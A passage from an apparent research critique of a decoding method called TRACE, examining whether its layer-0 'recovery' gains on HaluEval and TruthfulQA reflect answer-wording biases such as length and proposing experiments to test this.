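These clues can't explain much of recovery's published gain, because only about 43 TruthfulQA questions per model reach the operator. But they show that a fixed preference may not transfer between benchmarks, since choosing the shorter answer works very well on HaluEval's questions but is probably slightly harmful on TruthfulQA's.

Nobody appears to have tested whether wording accounts for recovery's gains. Given the formula for the layer-0 score, the gains can't come from knowledge of any part of the question except its last token. The formula doesn't show which features of the wording matter, or how much of the gain comes from the final layer's poor starting point.

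### The best defence of the operator

A defender of earliest-state recovery could accept that layer 0 does not depend on the question and still defend using it. TRACE uses layer 0 only when the final layer gives every candidate a low probability, and weak evidence is a good reason to rely on a prior, an estimate made before seeing the evidence. A doctor with an inconclusive test result likewise considers how common each disease is. Ranade also reports that raising the threshold from −1 towards 0 makes TRACE discard final scores that were high enough to keep, which fits this defence.

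The operator only partly works this way, because the candidates can all have low scores without being close to each other. Scores of −1.1 and −3.1 trigger recovery even though the first candidate leads by 2, while scores of −0.90 and −0.91 don't, even though the lead is only 0.01. If the aim is to use a prior when the evidence is weak, a small lead would be a better trigger than low scores.

A prior should also be combined with the evidence instead of replacing it. One simple way is to add a fraction $w$ of the layer-0 score to the final score:

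$$u_i = b_i + w\,s_{0,i}$$

Suppose two candidates have final scores of −1.1 and −1.3 and layer-0 scores of −9.30 and −9.29. With $w = 0.5$, their combined scores are −5.75 and −5.945, so the first candidate still ranks higher. TRACE would choose the second because its layer-0 score is 0.01 higher.

The most serious difficulty is that the layer-0 table concerns which tokens follow which, rather than the subject of the question, as the doctor's prior about diseases does. A common phrase can easily express a popular mistake. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted the last layer with layer 0 alone, they subtracted these same scores as a bias, and LLaMA-7B's results on TruthfulQA improved. The sign of $w$ is therefore an open question and may well differ between benchmarks.

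### Experiments that would settle it

The easiest check is to calculate how often the layer-0 ranking is right on HaluEval, overall and on the items where recovery runs. This requires only the embeddings, the final normalization, the output matrix and a list of the items. On the same items, a researcher could replace the layer-0 ranking with a coin toss or a rule that picks the shorter candidate. If the coin toss does as well, the layer-0 scores contribute nothing, and if the length rule does better, there is little reason to read layer 0.

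A second experiment would give each pair of candidates an unrelated question that ends in the same token. This can't change the layer-0 ranking, but at other layers the loss of accuracy would show how much the ranking depends on the question. The experiment should reuse the original decisions about which items to correct, because those depend on the final scores, which would change with the question.

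Matching the candidates for length and style is harder. Only 5% of HaluEval's false answers are as short as most of the true ones, so matching might leave about 25 of Ranade's 500 questions. Writing new false answers of the right length would be better.

For TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues have already done much of this work. They repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface clues, then restored any pairs that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six-feature classifier is only 52.2% accurate. The ranking of 14 language models stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.915), so the smaller set still seems to measure roughly what the full one does. Every question has two candidates, so all 476 would reach recovery in the low-I(M) models. But layer 0 could still respond to features the classifier doesn't include, such as particular names.

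They also had a language model generate 131 questions with the usual clues reversed, so that the false answer has the negation, the hedging or the extra length. A second model checked the questions, and the researchers then verified them by hand. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the original TruthfulQA was right on only 26.7% of them. Layer 0 should also do badly here if it favours negations, but it should do well if it favours short answers, even though it has no more information about the questions than before.

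The last experiment is to return a middle layer instead of layer 0, with everything else in TRACE unchanged. Halawi and colleagues' early-exit results make this the more natural version of the idea that the final layer has drifted, because a middle layer has at least processed the question. The two assumptions and the wording explanation predict different results:

| Explanation | A middle layer replaces layer 0 | Candidates matched for wording |
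|---|---|---|
| The final layer has drifted from a better earlier state | The gain stays or grows | The middle layer still beats the last |
| The late layers sharpen the right answer | The gain shrinks or becomes a loss | The last layer beats the middle one, and amplifying late changes helps |
| Layer 0 benefits from the candidates' wording | The gain depends on whether the middle layer shares layer 0's preferences | Layer 0 falls to about 50% |

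The wording explanation concerns only layer 0, so it is compatible with either of the others. Comparing the middle and last layers is informative only on matched candidates, because on the unmodified HaluEval a middle layer could also score higher by favouring short answers.

Choosing the middle layer would need some care. On the question about the Year of the Snake, the true answer was clearest at layer 3 in LLaMA-13B and Llama-3.3-70B, layer 5 in LLaMA-30B, layer 12 in LLaMA-7B, layer 13 in Ministral and layer 25 in Phi-4. The search that produced these depths excluded layer 0, which TRACE otherwise returns to in all six models. Picking the layer that does best on the test questions would inflate the result, so the layer should be chosen using separate questions.
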